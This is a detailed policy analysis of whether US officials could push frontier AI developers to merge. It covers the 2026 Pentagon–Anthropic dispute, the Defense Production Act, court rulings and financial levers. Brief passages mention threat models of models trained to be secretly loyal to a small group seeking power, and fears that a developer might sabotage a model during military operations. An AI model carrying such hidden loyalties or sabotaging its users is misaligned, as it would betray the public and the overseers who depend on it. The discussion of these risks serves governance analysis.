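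In *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, Lincicome (2026) counts 12 private companies in which the US government had taken direct stakes by February 2026. None of the deals he describes forced two companies to merge. Lincicome, a critic of these deals, points out that the agreements with US Steel, Intel and Nvidia followed threats, or at least the appearance of them. In those cases, the government's stake or share of revenue resulted from other levers rather than adding new pressure.

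He also argues that companies took part in almost all earlier American industrial policy voluntarily, though Western Air Express may be an exception. Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, agree that the recent deals are a dramatic departure. But they see them as building on a decade in which both parties relied more on export controls, screening, sanctions and tariffs. As these tools multiply, officials can more easily use one to get what another would not provide. Eichensehr and Deeks warn that this also encourages both companies and the government to act unlawfully.

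China's merger of the train makers CNR and CSR is the best example of state ownership being enough to force a merger. The state controlled both companies, and they merged even though their managers opposed it, according to CKGSB, a Chinese business school. But even a controlling owner may need political authority over the managers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Political Centralization Drives Upcoming Industrial Consolidation* notes that earlier attempts to consolidate Chinese state companies had failed, and attributes the better prospects in 2015 to Xi Jinping's centralised power.

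A waiver can be enough by itself when both companies already want to merge, as the American football leagues did in 1966. No unwilling company in the cases here agreed to merge because of a waiver alone.

### Do the harshest uses provoke the strongest reaction?

The airmail awards seem to support this claim. In its final reports, the Senate committee accused officials including Brown of having "flagrantly betrayed their trust" but also blamed Congress for passing bad laws, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. Western's connection with TWA ended in 1934, and the Delta Flight Museum says Western was back where it had started in 1926.

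But Western had faced only moderate pressure. LG faced much more and announced no lawsuit against the government. American courts did little to restrain the government in 2008 either. In a paper summarised by The Volokh Conspiracy, Davidoff and Zaring describe officials pushing the limits of their legal authority through a series of improvised deals. Zaring (2014) later asked why the courts had not responded to the crisis when the president and Congress had.

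The claim is therefore weak. A written decision and a later change of government seem to predict a reaction better than the severity of the pressure does. The losers in India's merger order and the Swiss bond write-off had a written decision they could challenge, and the next administration had Brown's contracts to cancel.

### The cases nobody knows about

Research on economic sanctions faces a similar problem. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) explains that a country that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has a reason to do so as soon as they are threatened. Most successful coercion should therefore end before sanctions begin, and studies of only imposed sanctions will underestimate how often coercion works.

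Boards can give in to government pressure privately and announce what looks like an ordinary merger. These hidden successes make pressure look less effective than it is, while private refusals make it look more effective.

Suppose officials press 100 companies to merge, and only 20 of the attempts become public. If 15 of those 20 companies merge, the success rate appears to be 75%. If 70 of the other 80 also merged, the true rate is 85%. If only 40 did, it is 55%. A reader who sees only the public cases can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, so the table is better evidence of how each lever works than of how often it succeeds.

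Asking the companies wouldn't solve the problem. In Gans's model, the owners' agreement to a deal is no evidence that they benefit from it, because they may be avoiding something worse.

The companies that gave in were also unusual. Penn Central, Chrysler, Asiana and Credit Suisse were bankrupt or close to it, and Bank of America and the Nigerian and Malaysian banks answered to a supervisor. Leaving aside mergers compelled by statute, the solvent companies without a supervisor that gave in were mainly LG, Western Air Express, American Marconi and some of the defence suppliers. The government controlled or strongly influenced something each of these companies could not easily replace, such as its credit, a mail route, its radio stations or most of its orders.

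Nissan is the clearest example of a company without that kind of dependence. It refused to merge with Renault and suffered no obvious penalty. But France had little power over a Japanese company, so its refusal is weak evidence of what a healthy company would do if its own government asked.

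## How much do frontier AI developers depend on the US government?

Anthropic is a better test than Nissan because its own government threatened it. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and the government banned it. The company kept growing, partly because a judge suspended most of the ban and partly because the leading AI developers earn very little from federal contracts. These developers are more exposed to government pressure through the companies that supply their computing power, several of which also work for the government.

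### Federal contracts and total revenue

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, and describes the four companies' relationship with the military as intimate. Even so, the agreements are small for companies of this size.

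| Developer | Pentagon AI agreement | Recent annual revenue | Full agreement as a share of one year's revenue | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | About $13 billion in 2025 | 1.5% | A non-profit foundation that appoints the board |
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | $47 billion, annualised, in mid-2026 | 0.4% | Its founders, through a special share |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Over $400 billion in 2025 (Alphabet) | 0.05% | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
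| Meta | None of this kind | About $200 billion in 2025 | None | Mark Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $200 million | About $15.5 billion forecast for SpaceX in 2025 | 1.3% | Elon Musk |

The Anthropic revenue figure comes from Your AI Reference (2026) and is a recent rate of sales projected over a full year. The percentages overstate dependence, because $200 million was a ceiling and Anthropic's agreement covered two years. But they also leave out sales to other agencies and to defence contractors, which mattered more in Anthropic's case.

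SpaceXAI is the exception, because its parent company depends heavily on the government. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 launches worth about $5.9 billion over several years, nearly 30 times the ceiling on xAI's agreement. SpaceX also needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio spectrum. However, the government needs SpaceX to carry its satellites and astronauts. When President Trump quarrelled with Musk in June 2025, he threatened to cancel Musk's contracts but did not do so.

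### Chips, data centres and power

Google runs its own data centres and designs many of its own AI chips, but relies on outside manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Meta and SpaceXAI also have their own data centres but buy most of their chips from Nvidia. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

Anthropic's supply arrangements are unusually well documented. According to InterCapital, Anthropic promised in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, agreed to invest up to $25 billion more. Google and the chip designer Broadcom will supply about another 3.5 gigawatts.

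Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX, although SpaceXAI is a competitor. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, almost a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue in mid-2026. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference.

Export licences matter only for chips sent abroad, but a data centre in the United States needs other approvals. Local governments usually decide whether a company can build on a site. Federal agencies get involved if, for example, the site is on federal land or construction would damage protected wetlands. States regulate most electricity suppliers, while federal commissions oversee interstate transmission and nuclear reactors. Gas turbines need air permits, and SpaceXAI got one for its Memphis site from the county health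 department.

Federal officials can therefore delay a new project more easily than they can shut down one already running. They would have more immediate influence if they could persuade a supplier to cut a developer off. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so each has government business to protect.

But suppliers would also lose revenue by dropping a developer. If the Pentagon made Amazon choose between its contract and Anthropic, Amazon would have to compare its part of that $9 billion with more than $100 billion from Anthropic. SpaceX would lose rent roughly equal to its forecast revenue for 2025, although it could use the capacity for its own models or find another tenant. Threatening to cancel one contract would probably not persuade either company to drop Anthropic. Officials would need to threaten more of the supplier's business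 or make dealing with the developer illegal.

### Who funds the developers

Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI spending from advertising profits, although both also borrow. OpenAI depends far more on investors. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to list its shares next year.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus Anthropic published in October, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing costs, about six times its cash, so it needs its revenue to keep growing.

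A company may need the government's cooperation to raise money. It cannot sell shares to the public until the Securities and Exchange Commission declares its registration effective, and CFIUS can review some foreign investments. These approvals matter most to a company that is running out of cash. In 2009, only the government would lend to Chrysler, and none of the five developers is in that position.

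Founders control four of the five companies, so an official who wanted one of them to merge would have few people to persuade. But shareholders who liked the government's offer could not easily replace the founders. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company indefinitely. With the employees' support, they can overrule the trust the company created to oversee its governance.

### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

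American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of what happened next.

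In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that in their emails the two sides argued about these limits, not about access to Claude.

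Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, other agencies or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

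The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the other implies that the military can't do without it.

### What Title I of the DPA allows

Title I of the DPA contains the act's main powers of compulsion. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that it lets the president do three things:

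- give government orders priority
- require a company to accept and perform a contract
- allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, on conditions the president considers necessary

The government regularly uses the first power, including for software. Applied to Anthropic, it would put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for the same product. The other two powers are broader and largely untested. The government used allocation to ration metals during the Korean War but has rarely used it since.

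It is unclear whether Title I can require a company to make a product it does not normally make. Some federal agencies believe it can. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress should have written this power clearly into the law if it intended to grant it. The act's regulations also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

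Anthropic's case depended on whether Claude without the two restrictions would count as a different product. If the Pentagon ordered it, the government could argue that it was buying the same software on different terms, and Title I lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that it didn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was asking for a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

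An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the retrained model would look much more like a new product. The order might also violate the First Amendment if courts treat a developer's training decisions as expression.

Hegseth never issued a DPA order. If he had, Anthropic would probably have had to comply under protest while it asked a court to block the order, because disobeying can be a crime. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to be right about the law if the threat changed Anthropic's behaviour. The act expires unless Congress renews it, and the extension in force during the dispute ran only until September 2026.

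Title I would have been of little use for arranging a merger in any case, because it covers contracts, materials, services and facilities and does not mention company ownership.

### The ban and the reasons for it

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That evening OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

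Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He said its leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them for permission to make an exception to a restriction.

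This last concern has some merit. A commander may need an answer in minutes, and a private company has no obvious right to decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects that a supplier creates uncertainty when it sells essential technology and keeps control over its lawful military uses.

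The fear of sabotage had much weaker grounds. Anthropic showed that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and that it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

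So the government had a reasonable case for buying from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. The government had a much weaker case for telling every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond first. The law behind this designation covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she held that this did not describe Anthropic. The law also gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company.

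In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation made under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

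On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The court also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, so the two courts not only interpreted different laws but also disagree about the government's motives.

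On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case. Morse pointed out that since 2018 the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

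For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Lin's ruling blocks the wider government ban and the boycott.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin that the full ban would eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was seeking a court order when it made these estimates, but the government did not rebut them.

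The damage so far looks much smaller. The Pentagon did leave, and in September it expected to have moved all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But investors valued Anthropic at about $965 billion by June, up from $380 billion in February, two weeks before the ban. The government told Lin that this growth showed the company had not been harmed. She replied that the growth reflected her order suspending the ban. Both may be partly right, since Anthropic's sales to other customers were also growing very fast.

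*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the dispute among the risks to its business. Anthropic had another standoff with the administration in June. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) expected the standoff to end within days and a similar one to follow six weeks later. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, in case the same kind of order cost it billions in revenue. A developer can therefore need officials' goodwill even if it doesn't need a formal licence to operate.

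At $965 billion, Anthropic was worth about 20 times its annualised revenue. At that multiple, losing $100 million a year from the Pentagon would reduce its value by about $2 billion. If the wider ban permanently cost it $4 billion a year in revenue, its value would fall by about $80 billion. If its owners expected a merger to cost them 15% of the company's value, or $145 billion, then by the calculation for a board's choice, neither loss would be large enough to make the board agree to merge, even if the government were certain to act.

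A boycott that included Amazon, Google and SpaceX could be large enough to make Anthropic merge, because Anthropic would lose most of its computing power. If that halved the company's value, the board should agree to merge once it thought the chance of a boycott was above 30%. Hegseth's announcement, read literally, would have imposed such a boycott, since all three companies work for the military. Lin's ruling that Hegseth had no authority to impose it therefore protects Anthropic far more than a renewed Pentagon contract would.

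The dispute also affects how developers will judge the next threat. The government carried out this threat almost immediately, which makes another one more credible. But government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could have secretly altered its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company from the ban. Companies have less reason to give in if they expect the government to punish them anyway.

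Accepting the Pentagon's demand would have cost Anthropic little money, but it refused because it considered the two restrictions essential to its purpose. Other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. As with the limits on buybacks, that is poor evidence that they would agree to merge. The government would also have a harder legal case against a developer that refused to merge, because both supply chain laws require a risk in what the company supplies, and refusing to merge does not make a model less safe to use.

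## Which levers could push frontier AI developers to merge?

Senator Mark Warner wondered aloud at a Washington conference whether merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps Amazon, would serve national security. He chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, a post he held until January 2025. He noted that the United States didn't have "three Manhattan Projects"; it had one. Warner doesn't seem to have pursued the idea, and his July 2026 AI agenda lists promoting competition as a priority (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026).

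A congressional commission made a more formal proposal in November 2024, when it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task (The Washington Times, 2024). But the commission wanted to support AI, cloud and data centre companies through long contracts, which would have left them separate. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that some technology leaders, including Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, still warned against such a project.

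By early December 2026, neither the government nor the leading developers appeared to have publicly proposed a merger between developers, though companies usually keep early talks secret. SpaceX absorbed xAI, but Elon Musk already controlled both. Other developers have cooperated without merging. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that by mid-September those three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

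### Would a single project be safer?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider what would change if the western developers merged into one project. The most obvious benefit is that they would stop racing each other, since a company that fears losing its lead may spend too little time on safety. But regulation could also slow a race between several companies, and competition gives developers reasons to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

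A single project could also pool the companies' chips, which might increase the American lead over China and leave more time to pause at a dangerous stage. jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, put that lead at about seven months in early 2026 in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. If pooling brought the American project forward by three months, the lead would grow to ten. But if China responded by combining its own developers and gained four months, the lead would shrink to six, and bureaucracy could reduce it further.

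The effect on security is just as hard to predict. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection for its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder.

Hadshar and Davidson mainly object that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, the public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, and the merged project would be closer to the government. Someone could more easily train its models to be secretly loyal to a small group, which might then use them to seize power. Officials could later change any rules against all this, whereas a competitor has its own reasons to keep operating. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

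Merging developers adds less to the danger if one of them is going to pull far ahead anyway. A merger might also make it easier to stop development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a US national project likely but too dangerous, yet points out that a later halt would involve fewer developers. A September 2026 lawsuit gives this argument some support. It accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A single company could slow down without such an agreement.

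### Control without a merger

Some people expect the government to take much more control of AI development without merging the companies. Officials could add reporting duties, inspections, security rules and limits on customers one at a time, and would take ownership only if all of these failed.

Cost is one reason to expect this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and predicts strong legal and political opposition to seizing them for less. Another reason is that, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), centralising development wouldn't require literal nationalisation, though the result could be similar in practice.

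Events since early 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. The government has threatened Anthropic, banned it from military work and asked developers to submit models for review, but it has not asked any of them to merge. Officials could use the eight levers below if they decided to seek a merger.

| Lever | Legal basis today | Most exposed | Likely result on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Procurement and supply chain laws | SpaceXAI, through SpaceX | Refusal |
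| Loans and guarantees | No general programme for AI data centres | OpenAI | Refusal while investors keep paying |
| Approval before release | Voluntary review | Anthropic and OpenAI | Delays, but no merger |
| Chip allocation | Title I of the Defense Production Act, largely untested for this | Anthropic and OpenAI | A merger only if the threat is credible |
| Government shareholdings | The company's consent or a new law | OpenAI | Little change unless the shares carry enough votes |
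| Antitrust clearance | Agencies' discretion not to sue | Google | A merger only if both companies want one |
| Informal pressure | None needed | SpaceXAI and Google | Agreement to cheap promises |
| New statute | Congress's power to take property for compensation | Anthropic and OpenAI | A merger, at a very high price |

### Contracts and cheap finance

Anthropic has kept growing without its Pentagon work, and OpenAI has even less reason to merge to protect its federal contracts. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so a merger that cost its owners 15% of that would cost them $210 billion. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. Even if each dollar of the agreement added $100 to OpenAI's valuation, losing it would cost the owners $20 billion, less than a tenth of the loss from merging.

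SpaceX has far more government business, so officials could threaten its launch contracts to make it combine SpaceXAI with another developer. However, the government still needs its rockets.

Loans look more promising because AI developers need so much money. Existing federal programmes can finance some energy projects and defence suppliers, but none funds AI data centres in general. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had discussed government guarantees for chip plants but not for data centres, according to a Reuters report listed in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

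A loan guarantee is worth much less to a healthy company than the amount of the loan. If the government guaranteed $100 billion of OpenAI's debt and this cut the interest rate by two percentage points, OpenAI would save $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over ten years. Its owners wouldn't give up $210 billion for those savings.

### Model approvals

The government's review of new models is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, although companies may not feel entirely free to ignore it. Sen. Mark Warner and other senators have complained that officials responded unpredictably to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Warner has proposed mandatory testing before deployment, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The MONITOR Act, a Senate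 bill, would go further and require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

Anthropic and OpenAI would have the most to lose from such a law, because Google and Meta can support themselves with advertising revenue. If a new model would earn $4 billion a month, a three-month delay would cost $12 billion, which is much less than either company's owners would lose in the mergers considered here. A permanent refusal would be far worse, since customers would leave for competitors with newer models.

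An official would still struggle to justify withholding approval until a company merged. Under a safety law, the official would presumably have to base the decision on the model's safety, and a rejected developer could argue in court that its ownership was irrelevant.

A general rule might work better, as Nigeria's minimum capital requirement did. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a finding by RAND, a research institute, that without government help developers may be unable to stop the best-equipped foreign states from stealing their model weights. If Congress required developers to be protected against such theft, and the government would provide that protection at only one site, they would have a strong reason to combine there. But they could share the site without merging, so the rule would have to forbid that.

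### Chips, with a worked example

Officials could in principle use Title I's allocation power to send scarce chips to one developer before another. They could also pressure suppliers privately. As jhallard points out, changes to chip deliveries take months or years to have an effect, whereas another company could start using an existing data centre within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI are more exposed than Google because they rent much of their computing power.

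A hypothetical developer is worth $1,000 billion and has revenue of $50 billion a year, of which only $0.5 billion comes from the federal government. It rents almost all its computing power. A merger would leave its owners with a stake worth $850 billion, so they would lose $150 billion. Investors value the company at 20 times its revenue, so losing its federal contracts would reduce its value by $10 billion. The other losses in the table are assumptions.

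| What the government threatens or offers | Loss if it carries out the threat | The board agrees to merge if the chance of this is above |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel all federal contracts | $10 billion | Never agrees |
| Delay a third of the developer's new chips for a year | $200 billion | 75% |
| Cut off its rented computing power | $600 billion | 25% |
| The same cut-off, plus finance worth $50 billion if it merges | $600 billion | 17% |

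The board must then judge how likely the cut-off is. Suppose it sees a 40% chance that officials will order suppliers to stop, and a 40% chance that such an order would survive in court long enough to do the damage. The chance of both is 16%, so the board refuses, though it comes close to accepting when the government adds the finance.

The calculation also leaves out the suppliers' losses. Suppliers could challenge the order themselves, or delay complying while the developer sued. But a developer that waits to see whether the threat is real may lose customers who are afraid to wait.

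### Public shareholdings

In June 2026 Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a proposal for the public to own 50% of AI companies such as OpenAI. Hajdari (2026) reports that Altman, Sanders and Trump all wanted the public to have a stake but disagreed about its size.

The government has no general power to take half of a healthy company without paying. It could bargain for shares, as it did with Intel, or Congress could pass a law to take them, though the government would probably have to pay for them. Half of OpenAI would cost about $700 billion at its September valuation.

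A government's voting rights would matter more than the percentage of shares it owned. The founders of Anthropic and Meta could keep control even if the public owned half of the ordinary shares. A government with most of the votes in two developers could replace both boards and merge the companies much more easily, but a stake like the US government's in Intel would mostly require it to support the existing directors.

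Supporters of public ownership also don't necessarily want a merger. Axios (2025) reports that Sanders called for the government to break up OpenAI eight months before his meeting with Altman.

### Antitrust clearance and the White House accord

Merger enforcement has eased under the Trump administration, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Federal agencies might therefore allow two leading developers to combine, but foreign authorities could object, and states and private plaintiffs could still sue. The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown shows that a friendly administration doesn't prevent such lawsuits. Google would probably have the most trouble getting a merger cleared because it has already lost an antitrust case over its dominance of internet search.

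Clearance would matter more if the developers came to want a merger for safety reasons. Yildirim reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation with competitors on safety, but Amodei hasn't asked to merge with them.

The White House has shown that it can get the companies to sign a joint agreement. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four levels of checks, including outside reviews and independent board-level oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as deliberately light-touch and as formalising the industry's self-regulation.

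Amodei signed the accord, which he called only "a start", even though the government was still fighting his company in court. This suggests that informal pressure can work quickly when companies give up little by agreeing. They would give up far more by merging, so this doesn't show that they would merge if Trump asked.

The meeting brought together most of the people who would have to approve a merger. Trump could have used it to suggest one, as Postmaster General Brown did with the airlines in 1930. But Brown could award airmail routes, while the accord offered the companies little except the administration's goodwill and perhaps a delay in stricter laws.

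### An act of Congress

Congress could pass a law merging developers that had resisted every other lever, but it would have to decide what to merge. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies. Google's and Meta's AI work is closely tied to the rest of their businesses, so the law would have to either split those companies first or merge their search, advertising and social media businesses too.

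Compensation would be expensive even if Congress paid mostly in shares of the new company. OpenAI's September valuation and Anthropic's June valuation add up to about $2.4 trillion. If a forced merger cut that total by 15%, the Treasury could owe the owners roughly $355 billion. The owners would probably argue for more, since Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion for Anthropic alone.

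Congress doesn't appear close to passing such a law. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found lawmakers divided even after the companies themselves warned about AI's risks. The following month, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a rush of competing Democratic proposals. The main bills would regulate developers as separate companies.

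### What would change the calculation?

A funding collapse would make the biggest difference. In jhallard's scenario, a public fight with the government causes a few important researchers to leave and makes investors nervous. The developer's valuation falls, so it can't easily raise money for computing contracts it has already signed. The government then guarantees its debts in return for board seats and more control. The scenario is invented, but the financial weakness it describes is real, since Anthropic had promised to spend about six times its cash on computing power, according to its prospectus.

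Suppose the value of the developer in the worked example falls from $1,000 billion to $300 billion, and a merger would leave its owners with $280 billion. Merging would then cost them only $20 billion. If the company would collapse without government loans, refusing to merge could cost them the full $300 billion, so the board should agree once it sees more than a 7% chance that officials will withhold the loans.

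The government might not sound convincing, though, because a large developer's failure would also hurt the cloud companies that had built data centres for it, giving officials their own reasons to lend. A richer company might also offer to buy the developer before US officials got involved. The government's main influence would then be deciding which buyer to allow.

A security emergency could affect the courts more than it affects the companies' finances. After a major theft of model weights or an attack using AI, judges might hesitate to block an order that officials called urgent. In the worked example, if the order's chance of surviving in court rose from 40% to 80%, the chance of a cut-off would double to 32%, and the board would agree to merge.

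But an emergency is also a bad time to reorganise several companies. Officials would probably want the best models, control over who could use them, and more secure buildings, and they could ask for these within days. Hashim and Irwin report that in October 2026 the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. A body like that could direct the companies while they stayed separate, so an emergency seems more likely to bring tighter control than a merger.

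### Could the researchers simply leave?

A merger transfers chips, contracts and model weights, but it can't make researchers stay. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many leading researchers are already rich. According to jhallard, losing three or four key people in a month can force a reorganisation that slows the whole company. jhallard also thought Meta still hadn't regained a place among the top American developers, even after it hired researchers from its competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars.

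Researchers have also left to start new companies before. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* traces nearly all the leading research teams back to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days.

The objection is therefore a good one, but its strength depends on how many developers merge. If two of the five combined, unhappy researchers could join one of the other three. If all five combined, they would have trouble finding enough chips elsewhere in the country to continue the same work. Some would still retire, go abroad or change fields, but many would probably stay.

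The risk of departures also makes boards more resistant to merging. Suppose the owners in the worked example expected so many people to leave that their stake in the merged company would be worth $750 billion instead of $850 billion. They would then lose $250 billion by merging, and the board would refuse to merge under a threat to cut off its computing power unless the chance of a cut-off exceeded 42%, up from 25%.

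A government that mainly wanted the researchers in one place might not need a merger. Large technology companies already license smaller developers' technology and hire their best people without taking on the rest of the company. *Warren, Wyden, Blumenthal Call on Federal Regulators to Investigate Meta, Google, NVIDIA* (2026), from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, calls these deals "de facto" mergers. Officials could encourage such a deal between two frontier developers, but each researcher could still turn down the job.
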